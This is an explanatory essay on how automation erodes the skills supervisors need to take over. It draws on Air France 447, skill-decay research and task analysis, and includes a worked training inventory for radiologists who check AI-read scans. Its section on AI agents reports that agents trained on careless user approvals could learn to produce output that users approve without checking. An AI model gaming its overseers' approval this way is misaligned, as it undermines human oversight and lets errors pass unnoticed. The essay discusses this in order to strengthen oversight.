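# Training human supervisors to take over interpretive work from automation

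## Why automation weakens the people who must take over from it

In many workplaces, a machine does routine work while a human supervisor oversees it and must correct it or take over from it. Pilots monitor an autopilot, operators monitor software that controls a chemical plant, and radiologists sign reports on scans that a program has already marked up. A takeover occurs when the supervisor does the automated task because the system has failed, is unavailable or cannot handle a case. Much of that work is interpretive, which means working out what evidence means, for instance by diagnosing a fault, reading an image or judging whether an output is right. Automation removes most of the supervisor's everyday practice at such tasks, so training has to replace it.

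The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how much can depend on interpretation. On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with the captain resting and two copilots in the cockpit. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigator, the BEA, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings stopped agreeing and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and in less than a minute the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings met the air too steeply to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

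The original fault was brief. The left-hand display showed a wrong speed for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most. Both copilots noticed within about ten seconds that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the procedure that covers this. No message on the fault display named the problem. Many other messages appeared, whereas the training session a few months earlier had included none. The copilot at the controls may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. Pilots' theoretical training linked heavy vibration both to excessive speed and to an approaching stall, but on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. Although the crew had evidence of what was happening, the BEA judged that they never understood it.

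In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, reversing a 2023 acquittal. According to Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*, the court faulted Air France for failing to provide pilot training, and Airbus for underestimating the sensor problem and not properly informing crews. Both companies are appealing, so the verdict is not final. If the verdict stands, the organisations behind a crew will have a duty to prepare it for rare takeovers.

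### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), published twenty-six years before the crash, explains why a reliable machine can leave people unready for such a moment. It deals mainly with process plants and takes some examples from the flight deck.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must check that the machine is working properly and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it isn't.

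Operators who only monitor an automated process do not use the skills they need to take over from it. When a process has to move to a new level, an experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. This also makes faults harder to diagnose, because an operator who sees the output swinging cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Operators' knowledge of the process suffers too, because people most easily remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom theory without practical exercises leaves them little they can use.

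Monitoring is no substitute for this practice, and people are bad at it. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Requiring a written log does not solve the problem, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that a person cannot check the computer's decisions in real time if the company installed it because it decides faster and on more information than a person can. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

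Finally, operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong with the process and unusual actions are needed, so they ought to be more skilled and less loaded than average. Instead, months of monitoring have eroded their skill, and their clumsy control adds to the load. This leads to the paper's last irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because they rarely need anyone to intervene.

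Bainbridge's five-page paper makes an argument and does not report an experiment. The contrast between smooth and swinging control came from studies of experienced and inexperienced operators, not from studies of the same operators before and after automation. It is a plausible inference that experienced operators who only monitor come to control the plant like inexperienced ones. Bainbridge also recognised that people do not need to take over in every failure. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant can shut itself down. Where a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. Training for takeover matters most when someone must stabilise the system and has at least a little time to think, as with an aircraft in flight. Operators who face frequent alarms get practice in their ordinary work.

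### Three causes of a failed takeover

A supervisor who fails at a takeover may have lost the skill, lost track of the situation, or deferred to the machine. These causes can look identical to an observer. Flight 447 shows signs of all three, and more flying practice would have addressed only the loss of skill.

**Faded skill.** Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of use, whatever the reason for the disuse. After initial training, an airline pilot is unlikely to approach a stall more than a few times in a career. Yet the BEA points out that the aircraft's safety model was based on the assumption that pilots would still recognise the signs and remember the response. The remedy is to practise the underlying task, including through refresher training, which is scheduled practice or testing after initial training, meant to stop a skill from fading.

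**Loss of situation awareness** means not knowing the current state of the work because the machine has been handling it. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. The captain of flight 447, by contrast, came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and found the aircraft near the altitude where he had left it, but falling fast. He would have had to question the copilots to learn what had happened, and there was no time.

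The captain had been resting, but a supervisor who is present and passive can be nearly as unprepared to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make recommendations, and studied what people did after it failed. People with low awareness of the situation also tended to decide more slowly. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because people had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it, and that the loss depended on how much control they had kept. Because a laboratory task is too short for skills to fade, the experiment helps separate the effects of lost awareness from those of lost skill.

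The remedy here is to keep the supervisor involved, or to provide time and information at the handover. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, discuss intermediate levels of automation, in which person and computer share the task, as one way to keep the supervisor involved. Skill helps a little, since an expert can reconstruct a situation from fewer clues. The captain could see a nose-up attitude of about 15 degrees and had probably heard the stall warning. A pilot with more experience of stalls might have recognised one from these clues without knowing what had happened earlier.

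**Automation bias** means accepting a machine's output, or its silence, without enough independent checking. The A330's flight director is a pair of bars on the pilot's display that show where to point the aircraft. On flight 447, the bars disappeared and came back several times. Four seconds before the long stall warning, they returned in a mode set to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thinks the copilot at the controls probably tried to follow them without checking the mode, and notes that the procedure for unreliable airspeed recommends switching the flight director off for this reason.

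Yet the same crew did not believe a stall warning that was correct, and almost all crews who had heard it in earlier incidents had also found it surprising and irrelevant. Telling these pilots to trust their instruments less would have helped them disregard the bars, but it would also have made them more likely to dismiss the warning. They did not know which indications remain valid when the speed readings fail, and they were not in the habit of checking one indication against another.

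In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that people monitor a machine poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts in the underlying task and beginners had this problem, and simple practice did not fix it. Remedies have to change the checking itself: what the display shows, how much else the supervisor must do at the same time, and whether anyone tests the checks. One such test is to plant a known error, called a seeded error, among the cases and see whether the supervisor finds it.

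An organisation can tell these causes apart by varying the test conditions. A person's unaided performance, with the automation switched off or hidden, shows whether they have the skill. Someone who does well unaided but misses the machine's errors when its output is visible is probably deferring to it. Someone who does well from the start of a case but poorly when dropped into the middle of one lacks an understanding of the situation. Neither person would benefit from more practice at the task itself, because both already have the skill.

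### Skills that fade and skills that never form

These examples involve two kinds of skill. Manual skill is the ability to control the process by hand, making the right amount of correction at the right moment, and interpretive skill is the ability to work out what the evidence means. The crew of flight 447 failed at both. Their first roll corrections were too large and rocked the aircraft from side to side, and nobody identified the stall. The interpretive failure was decisive, because even a pilot with perfect manual control would still have held the nose up if he believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. A radiologist or a programmer reviewing code has almost no manual skill to lose, so findings about hand control have little bearing on either.

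The reason a skill is missing also matters. Deskilling is the decay of a skill because automation has taken over the work that kept it in use. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because automation did the work from the start. The two copilots of flight 447 had probably never acquired part of the skill they needed at high altitude, because they had done no in-flight training in flying by hand there. Stalls are also rare for any airline pilot, with or without an autopilot, so calling the crew deskilled would be too simple.

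The people who monitored automated process plants in the early 1980s had once run them by hand. Bainbridge described a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. An organisation may therefore look safe for years after it automates and become less safe as those people retire. Refresher training will not help their successors much, because they never learned the skills in the first place. They need the original training, with real cases and feedback. They are also harder to assess, because there is no earlier record to measure a decline against.

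### Why the question has returned with AI agents

AI agents are programs, mostly using large language models, that carry out many steps on their own, such as planning, writing and running software. Developers and regulators commonly address the agents' risks by having a person check them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Such rules assume that the person can do this.

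Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, dispute that assumption and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." Agents produce more plans, actions and explanations than a person can read, and they repeatedly ask for permission to continue, so users start approving without looking. Users also do less of the underlying work, and some may never learn it. The paper also describes a danger that was absent from the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers may treat users' approvals as evidence of success when they train the next version, so careless approvals could train agents to produce output that users will approve without checking.

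The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. It draws on earlier research into automation and human-computer interaction, and on developers' accounts of losing touch with the code they review. Much of this evidence concerns deference more than lost skill. For instance, experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests, mistakes that developers can make without having lost any skill.

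Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is still running. This difference is a good reason to expect the user's task to be harder, but it is not evidence that anyone's unaided performance has fallen, and self-reports cannot establish that either.

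In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. Their framework for human oversight, which came out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, treats interpreting warning signs as a separate requirement from having the information and noticing it. It also lists skill as one of the things an overseer needs to intervene. The framework is conceptual. Gaube and colleagues tried out their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis to see whether it helped people document oversight, but they did not measure skill. On skill loss, they cite Bainbridge and other earlier work, including a case study of skill erosion under cognitive automation and a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

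Both papers draw heavily on research from older fields, which applies only partly here. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* on how people work with automation, to see what might apply to office processes. That research mostly covers tasks of perception and movement, often in emergencies, and they warn against applying it directly to office work. For someone who reviews an agent's code or accounts, the parts of Bainbridge's argument about memory, feedback and monitoring probably carry over, since none of them depends on manual skill or quick reactions. The part about an emergency at the controls carries over less well, because a reviewer can often stop the agent and take an afternoon to work out what it did. The captain of flight 447 did not have that time, but more time does not give a reviewer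 a skill they have lost or never learned.

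## Deciding which skills supervisors need to keep

Keeping a skill in use takes staff time, so an organisation should first decide whether it needs people as the fallback. Bainbridge noted that a plant can shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. They point out that the organisation may need little or no human skill in reserve if a second source of checks is good enough, or if it can safely delay the decision, suspend the service or bring in outside experts in time.

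| Fallback | Work it suits | Main weakness | Skill people still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person takes over | Work that cannot stop but leaves some time to think | The person's skill may have faded | The whole task, unaided |
| A second, independent system | Work that is too fast or too plentiful for people | It may make the same mistake as the first | Deciding which system to believe when they disagree |
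| Delaying the decision | Work that can wait, such as most changes to software | A backlog builds up, and some of it may be urgent | Picking out the cases that cannot wait |
| Suspending the service | Work that has a safe stopped state | Users lose the service, which can itself do harm | Stopping and restarting safely |

Each alternative to human takeover still requires some interpretive skill, but much less than takeover does. Delay is often the easiest alternative. A reviewer of AI-written code can usually hold a change back until the checking tool is available again, but a pilot cannot delay responding to a stall.

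A second system helps only if it fails on different cases from the first. Two scan-reading programs that learned from the same mislabelled images would probably give the same wrong answer. Gan and Gan warn that a human reviewer and a second model may also rely on the same incorrect reference material, so adding a person does not guarantee independence. A buyer can test for this by giving both checkers the same set of known errors and counting the ones that both miss.

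An organisation that relies on people can require less skill of them if it accepts more false alarms during an outage. In one of Gan and Gan's simulations, staff who had lost most of their skill caught 21.5% of errors when they wrongly flagged 5% of sound cases, and 50.6% when they could wrongly flag 20%. In a hospital, that would mean sending many more healthy patients for further tests, which may be tolerable for a night but not for a month.

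All of these plans start when someone realises that the machine has failed, but a machine can fail without anyone noticing. Gan and Gan suggest regularly scoring the checker on new cases with known answers, which does not depend on a supervisor noticing the failure.

### When to let a skill go

Some skills do become unnecessary. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in the United States, once worried that younger doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, Chehade told a conference, they no longer need to know, because surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery. Tanner (2026) reports the remark in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, but it is one surgeon's recollection, comes with no complication rates, and leaves out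 the patients who needed open surgery before the tools improved. These surgeons also exchanged one manual skill for another, whereas a supervisor whose machine reads the scans may practise nothing in place of reading them.

The case for letting a skill lapse is stronger in diagnosis, where the machine can outperform the doctor. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of hard published cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. The comparison favoured the system, because the physicians were all generalists and worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. Tanner also reports a Harvard-led study from 2026 in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at triaging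 emergency-room patients, recommending diagnostic tests and managing cases. A doctor who often overrules such a system will probably make more mistakes than one who doesn't, and might find a better use for the hours needed to stay practised at unaided diagnosis.

A diagnostic AI's test scores describe how it performs when it is working and the cases resemble those in the test. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates an AI's capability, meaning how good its output is when it functions, from its reliability, meaning how often it functions. Greater capability does not by itself change how often people have to step in. During an outage, the choice is between an unaided doctor and no diagnosis, so the AI's score is irrelevant. When a case falls outside its range, the AI may still produce an answer, and someone has to recognize that the answer should not be trusted.

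Gan and Gan's simulations show that an organisation can make a sensible choice about practice and still miss most errors when its checker fails. With the best of three checkers, the organisation caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked. It kept up no routine practice, because practice was no longer worthwhile, and it caught only 21.5% when the checker first failed. With the weakest checker, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. Over a long period that included outages, the organisation with the best checker still missed fewer errors on average, 8.8% against 15.0%. These results come from a model with assumed costs and rates of skill loss, so they show that the pattern is possible but don't measure how common it is. They suggest that average performance is the wrong basis for dropping a skill when a single bad outage could be catastrophic.

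People may also need a skill to judge a machine's work, even if they never do that work themselves. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that society might give up driving for safety and convenience, but argues that scientists must keep enough practical knowledge to critically evaluate an unexpected result from an AI system.

A reasonable rule is to stop teaching a skill only when another fallback covers every important situation in which people would have used it. Surgeons, for example, could stop learning to open the abdomen only once other techniques, or colleagues who still had the skill, could handle the complications that used to require it. An organisation can apply the rule only if it knows which skills those situations require.

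### Applied cognitive task analysis

Experts find much of what they know hard to put into words, so asking them to list their skills works poorly. Applied cognitive task analysis draws out this knowledge with three interviews and a summary table. Militello, Hutton and colleagues developed the method for the US Navy (*Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, 1997), whose course designers had good methods for recording what people did but little guidance on recording how they made judgements. It is meant for people who have not studied cognitive psychology (Militello, 2026), so a training manager could use it.

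The analyst begins with a **task diagram**, for which an expert breaks the task into three to six steps and says which need the most skill. Limiting the number of steps keeps the conversation from getting too detailed, and later interviews concentrate on the difficult steps.

In the **knowledge audit**, the analyst asks the expert for real examples of several aspects of expertise:

- working out how a situation arose and where it is heading
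- seeing the whole picture
- noticing what others miss
- working efficiently
- improvising
- monitoring one's own performance
- spotting anomalies
- knowing when equipment misleads

For each example, the expert describes the cues and strategies involved and explains why a beginner would struggle. One fire commander explained that experienced firefighters searching a smoke-filled building stop, hold their breath and listen for victims, whereas beginners can mistake the sound of their own breathing for someone else's. A behavioural description of the same task might record only that the crew searched the building.

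In a **simulation interview**, the expert works through a difficult scenario, preferably an existing training one. A paper exercise with a map is enough, because realism matters less than difficulty. The expert identifies the main events and, for each one, says what they would do, how they read the situation, which cues they relied on and what mistakes a beginner might make. In a fire scenario, a commander listed signs that a building was about to collapse, including cracking walls, groaning floors and popping metal girders. Giving several experts the same scenario shows where they disagree.

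Finally, the analyst combines the interviews in a **cognitive demands table**, which lists each difficult element, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies experts use. Militello and colleagues recommend interviewing three to five experts.

In a test of the method, 23 graduate students interviewed fire commanders or naval electronic warfare technicians. About half had learned the method, and the rest planned their own interviews. In the tables produced with the method, 93% of the items concerned thinking and not just facts or actions, but the two groups' results differed little. The samples were small, and everyone had attended a two-hour introduction that covered the cognitive demands table, so the table alone may account for much of the benefit. Knowing the field also mattered. Expert raters judged 92% of the students' learning objectives accurate in firefighting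 but only 54% in electronic warfare, where the students struggled with the technical vocabulary.

To use the method for takeovers, an analyst has to change the scenario, because the method looks for what separates experts from beginners in the current job, which includes the automation. In the simulation interview, the analyst should remove the automation partway through or have it give a wrong answer. The analyst can also benefit from interviewing people who did the work before automation, while the organisation still employs some.

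### Two inventories from aviation

In *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) used all four steps to study how private pilots plan a flight in good visibility. Flight planning suits the question because software now does most of the arithmetic. The six pilots, including three instructors, averaged 1,100 flight hours, and each session lasted about an hour. The task diagram broke planning into eight main steps. For the simulation interview, each pilot planned a trip from Ames, Iowa, to Minneapolis in a small Cessna, thinking aloud while using a map, weather reports and a hand-operated flight computer.

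The cognitive demands table listed four difficult elements: dealing with uncertainty about what lies ahead, noticing that something is wrong, deciding whether the flight is viable and combining all the preflight information. Volz drew 13 skills from the interviews: calculating, estimating, noticing, organising, controlled processing (weighing many variables deliberately), reasoning, problem-solving, scanning, anticipating, predicting, recognising patterns, communicating and prioritising.

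Volz judged calculation and estimation the skills most vulnerable to decay. The pilots said they let software calculate the exact fuel requirement but estimate it themselves first, and recheck the inputs if the two figures disagree. Beginners tend to accept whatever number comes out, even after typing in a wrong value. A pilot who can no longer estimate therefore can't check the software this way and is also less able to work without it.

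The evidence that these skills are vulnerable to decay is weaker than the evidence that they matter. Volz inferred the vulnerability largely from what pilots said beginners find difficult, but a skill that is hard to learn does not necessarily fade quickly. Volz then tested the idea in a nine-week experiment with students, because interviews cannot measure decay. Some of the 13 skills, such as reasoning and problem-solving, are also defined too broadly to train or test on their own.

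*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a report by the manufacturer Honeywell for the US Federal Aviation Administration, contains a larger inventory of what airline pilots need to know and do to manage an aircraft's flightpath. The inventory divides four objectives into 16 cognitive tasks and connects each skill to a task. Two pilots walked the researchers through flights in an Airbus A320 and a Boeing 737, which produced a list of 19 skills. The researchers reduced the list to ten after five more pilots reviewed the material.

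| Objective | Cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Understand the plan for the flight and prepare the aircraft | Eight checks: local knowledge of the route and airports; winds and weather; expected altitudes and wind changes; weight; fuel plan and reserves; flight times and fuel burn; maintenance status; flight plan against route |
| Make sure the crew shares that understanding | One task: brief the crew and confirm that they have the same picture |
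| Check that present position and energy match the plan | Three tasks: identify the actual state; identify the intended state; compare them |
| Check that the path ahead and the energy trend match the plan | Four tasks: identify the actual trend; identify the intended trend; compare them; decide on any correction |

The ten skills are collecting information, assessing how much it matters, integrating it, interpreting what one sees and hears, estimating, predicting, comparing, planning, communicating and building a mental picture of the situation. Each task draws on some of these skills and on three kinds of knowledge. Declarative knowledge consists of facts, such as how the autopilot's modes interact with the flight computer. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as finding a speed restriction on the right display page. General knowledge includes a sense of how an aircraft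 behaves, such as how weight and air temperature affect its climb. The inventory also lists a source for each kind of knowledge, such as a manual, training or experience, which helps a training manager decide what people can revise at a desk and what they have to practise.

To compare an aircraft's actual height with its intended height, for instance, a pilot must know where each figure appears and what the current autopilot mode will do next, collect both figures and notice any difference. A pilot who fails at this may be good at comparing but have forgotten a fact about the autopilot, in which case training in comparison would waste time.

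The inventory covers only normal operations, which is a serious gap for a training programme aimed at takeovers. When the speed readings failed on Air France flight 447, the crew needed to know which instruments were still valid, and an inventory of normal flight could easily miss that. Expert opinion about skill decay also needs testing. Lubold and colleagues thought that collecting and integrating information might hold up better than predicting and planning, but their simulator study suggested the reverse.

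Estimation appears in both inventories, but estimating fuel before take-off differs from estimating whether an aircraft will reach a given height in time. A skill with the same name in two fields relies on different cues and knowledge in each, so a hospital or an accounting firm can borrow the structure of these inventories but has to fill in the details from its own work.

### A worked inventory for reviewing AI-read scans

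Suppose a hospital's AI reads chest CT scans. It marks suspected abnormalities, measures nodules (small spots on the lung), puts urgent scans at the top of the queue and drafts a report, which a radiologist checks and signs. The hospital plans for radiologists to take over during an overnight outage and for scans that the AI cannot read reliably, such as those taken after major chest surgery. During an outage, routine follow-up scans will wait and radiologists will read the urgent ones unaided.

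The ratings below are illustrative. A real hospital would base them on interviews, work records and tests.

| Skill | Need at takeover | Remaining practice | Likely decay | Harm if absent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a scan that carries no marks | High | Low | High | High | Train |
| Recognising a scan that the AI cannot read reliably | High | Low | Medium | High | Train |
| Picking out urgent scans from an unsorted queue | High | Low | Low | High | Train |
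| Combining the scan with the patient's history and earlier scans | High | Medium | Medium | High | Test |
| Judging whether a suspicious area is disease | High | High | Low | High | Test |
| Telephoning urgent findings to the treating doctor | High | High | Low | High | Leave to daily work |
| Measuring the growth of a nodule by hand | Low | Low | High | Low | Let go |

The need ratings depend on the hospital's fallback plan. Measuring nodules rates low because follow-up scans can wait until the AI returns. If the hospital decided they could not wait, the rating would rise. If it bought a second scan-reading system and showed that the two rarely missed the same things, there would be less need for unaided searching when only one system was down.

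Ratings of how much practice radiologists still get at each skill should be based on records of their work, since job titles are a poor guide to it. Judging suspicious areas rates high because radiologists do it every day, but they do it with the AI's opinion in view. Testing them with the AI's marks hidden would show whether this daily work maintains the skill. Searching rates low because the marks direct radiologists' eyes before they start to search.

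The decay ratings are the least certain. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the field evidence that people who use AI become less capable without it consists of one contested observational study of colonoscopy, a pattern borrowed from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. The hospital should therefore replace these guessed ratings with its own test results as soon as it can.

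It is better to apply the ratings in order than to add them up. If a rating earned three points for making training more urgent and one for making it less urgent, measuring nodules and judging suspicious areas would both score eight. Yet measuring nodules is a fading skill that nobody will need, while judging suspicious areas is essential and done every day. The hospital first drops any skill rated low for need or harm. It then trains the remaining skills that people now get little practice in, and tests those whose daily practice may be less useful than it looks. The decay rating decides only which skill to train first.

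Each skill on the list then needs an entry like those in a cognitive demands table. Searching an unmarked scan is difficult because the radiologist has no cue for where to look or when to stop. A common error is to stop after finding one abnormality and miss a second. A useful strategy is to go through the chest in the same order every time. Much of what radiologists need to recognise an unsuitable scan is factual knowledge of which scanners and patients the AI's developer tested it on. They can revise this from a single page but still need practice applying it to real images. Radiologists who trained after the AI arrived may never have learned to search an unmarked scan and will need full instruction.

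The hospital's short list of skills to train, in order, is:

1. Search an unmarked chest scan in a fixed order, and continue after the first finding.
2. Decide, before seeing the AI's output, whether a scan is of a kind that the AI can read reliably, and give the reason.
3. Sort a mixed queue into scans to read now and scans that can wait.

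## How fast unused skills fade, and which fade first

The decay ratings in the hospital's inventory were guesses. Research on skill retention can help replace them because it shows what makes a skill fade faster or slower, but it does not supply a ready-made rate for reading scans or reviewing code.

### How to read a retention curve

A retention curve shows how well people perform a skill at increasing times since they last used it. To find a point on the curve, researchers train a group, test it, leave it without practice for a while and test it again. Studies score performance in different ways, so reviewers convert each change to a common unit:

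d = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out people's scores are. A d of −1 means that the average person has dropped to a score that about 84% of the group beat when training ended.

A d of −1.4 means that the average person now scores below about 92% of the group's scores at the end of training. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) wrongly explains it as the average person performing at less than 92% of their earlier level, which sounds like a mild loss. The value of d also doesn't show whether people are still good enough at the task. If everyone finishes training with nearly the same score, a small drop produces a large d, and all of them may still be competent.

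Retention tests can also hide part of the loss, because people relearn during the test. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives the example of a golfer who misses the first putt of a test by more than two feet but lands the rest within six inches of the hole, so the average looks fine. In 378 of the 1,352 results that Tatel collected from many studies, people did better after a gap in practice than before it, and in 122 of those cases the gap was longer than a week. A supervisor may get only one attempt at a takeover, so an organisation should score the first attempt separately.

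### What changes the slope

People who learn a skill more thoroughly usually keep more of it. *The Doing*, Gawron's (2019) review of retention research, describes an experiment by Youngling and colleagues on simulated space missions, in which people who had practised 60 times lost twice as much skill as people who had practised 120 times. But the advantage can disappear. Ammons and colleagues gave students either one hour or eight hours of practice at keeping a moving target lined up, and after two years without practice the two groups performed equally well. Arthur and colleagues could not determine in their meta-analysis how much extra practice helps, because 83% of their results came from studies that either did not vary the amount of practice or did not report it.

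Arthur and colleagues found that performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, with an average d of −1.15 against −0.75. Their cognitive category covers perception, problem-solving and decisions, so it includes most interpretive work. Accuracy fell more than speed (−1.00 against −0.32), so a supervisor who still works quickly may be making more mistakes than before. But 88% of these results came from laboratory studies, which may exaggerate the problem. Tatel found that accuracy fell faster on laboratory tasks than on real-world ones, by about 0.11 standard deviations a month, and that people generally retained complex tasks better than simple ones.

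Loss grows with the length of disuse. For accuracy, Tatel's results fit a straight line:

loss in standard deviations ≈ 0.25 + 0.08 × months without regular use

The estimated loss is about half a standard deviation after three months and 1.2 standard deviations after a year. Individual skills can differ widely from these estimates, because the length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation between studies. In one experiment that Gawron reviews, Johnson taught people to run a conveyor painting process with 83 steps and 24 settings, and found no significant loss after 70 days. In Tatel's data, accuracy fell more slowly when people had at least a few chances to perform the skill during the gap, but there was no clear benefit for speed.

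Finally, people do better when the test resembles their training. In the results Arthur and colleagues combined, d was −0.94 when people returned to the same place and followed the same test procedure, and −2.07 when something had changed. The second figure comes from only four results, so its size is uncertain. The direction is still a concern for anyone preparing supervisors for takeovers, because a real failure seldom looks like the training session. The crew of Air France flight 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed, but without the many fault messages that appeared during the flight. A retest in the same simulator with the same scenario will probably overstate how ready people are.

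### Where the meta-analyses disagree

Tatel repeated the older analysis using only studies published by 1998 and only skills that involve physical movement. The table compares the average losses in standard deviations. The number in brackets shows how many results each average is based on. Tatel's column covers only measures of accuracy.

| Time without use | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, physical skills |
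|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

Where there is plenty of data, the two analyses disagree most about the first week. Tatel suggests this is because the older analysis included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly. The two analyses roughly agree about gaps of six months to a year. Beyond a year, both have too few results to be much use, and the 1998 paper's abstract gives a loss of 1.4 while its table gives 1.27.

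Neither column falls smoothly, partly because each row combines different tasks and different people. The first column therefore does not show that people recover their skills between the second week and the third month. A third meta-analysis, by Wang and colleagues (2013), covered only training relevant to organisations. According to Tatel, it found a loss of 0.71 after three to six months, about half the figure from Arthur and colleagues.

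The analyses also conflict on whether fixed procedures, such as a pre-flight check, fade faster than continuous tasks, such as tracking a target. Arthur and colleagues expected fixed procedures to fade faster, but found that continuous tasks did. Tatel found no difference in accuracy, but fixed procedures faded faster when the score combined speed and accuracy. A training manager cannot safely rank skills on this distinction alone.

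*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a version of Tatel's analysis published in *Psychological Bulletin*, gives the newest estimates. Without regular use, people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, 13 months by speed and 11 months by a combination of the two. These figures apply to skills such as resuscitation or operating equipment. Tatel excluded tasks without a significant physical component, including visual search, so there is no comparable half-life for finding a nodule on a scan. Of the 493 gaps in use that Tatel analysed, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that flaws in design and measurement still prevent a definitive answer to how much skill people keep.

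### What pilots kept and what they lost

Aviation allows a closer look at interpretive skill because a pilot flying without automation has to work out where the aircraft is and whether the instruments are right, as well as control it. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls survived well if people had learned it well, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. These included recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps, picturing the aircraft's position, doing calculations and recognising abnormal situations.

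Gawron adds details from a 1960 report of the work. The trainees had practised either five or ten times, and those who had practised ten times still performed better after the gap. Skill at emergency procedures faded more than skill at procedures that were part of controlling the aircraft in flight. Sitterley and Berge found a similar split in 1972 with simulated spacecraft. Control skill held up reasonably well for three months, but performance of procedures had dropped sharply after one month.

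Airline pilots, by contrast, work constantly but leave much of the flying to automation. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The seven captains and nine first officers averaged 17,844 hours of flight time. A second pilot carried out routine requests but did not offer advice or point out problems.

The pilots flew with three levels of automation:

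- With full automation, the autopilot steered, the autothrottle set the power and the flight director showed the pilot where the aircraft should point.
- With partial automation, pilots steered by hand but followed the flight director, and the autothrottle still set the power.
- With "raw data", they steered by hand and worked from the basic instruments, without the autopilot or flight director.

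All 16 pilots had trained extensively in raw-data flying early in their careers, but only two still practised it even sometimes. Most of their control skill was still intact, and flying by hand on arrival did not significantly increase errors of course, speed or altitude. They did worse in the missed approach, when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. There they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with raw data, against 2 of 32 with the flight director. Their control was weakest when a lot was happening at once, as it often is in a takeover.

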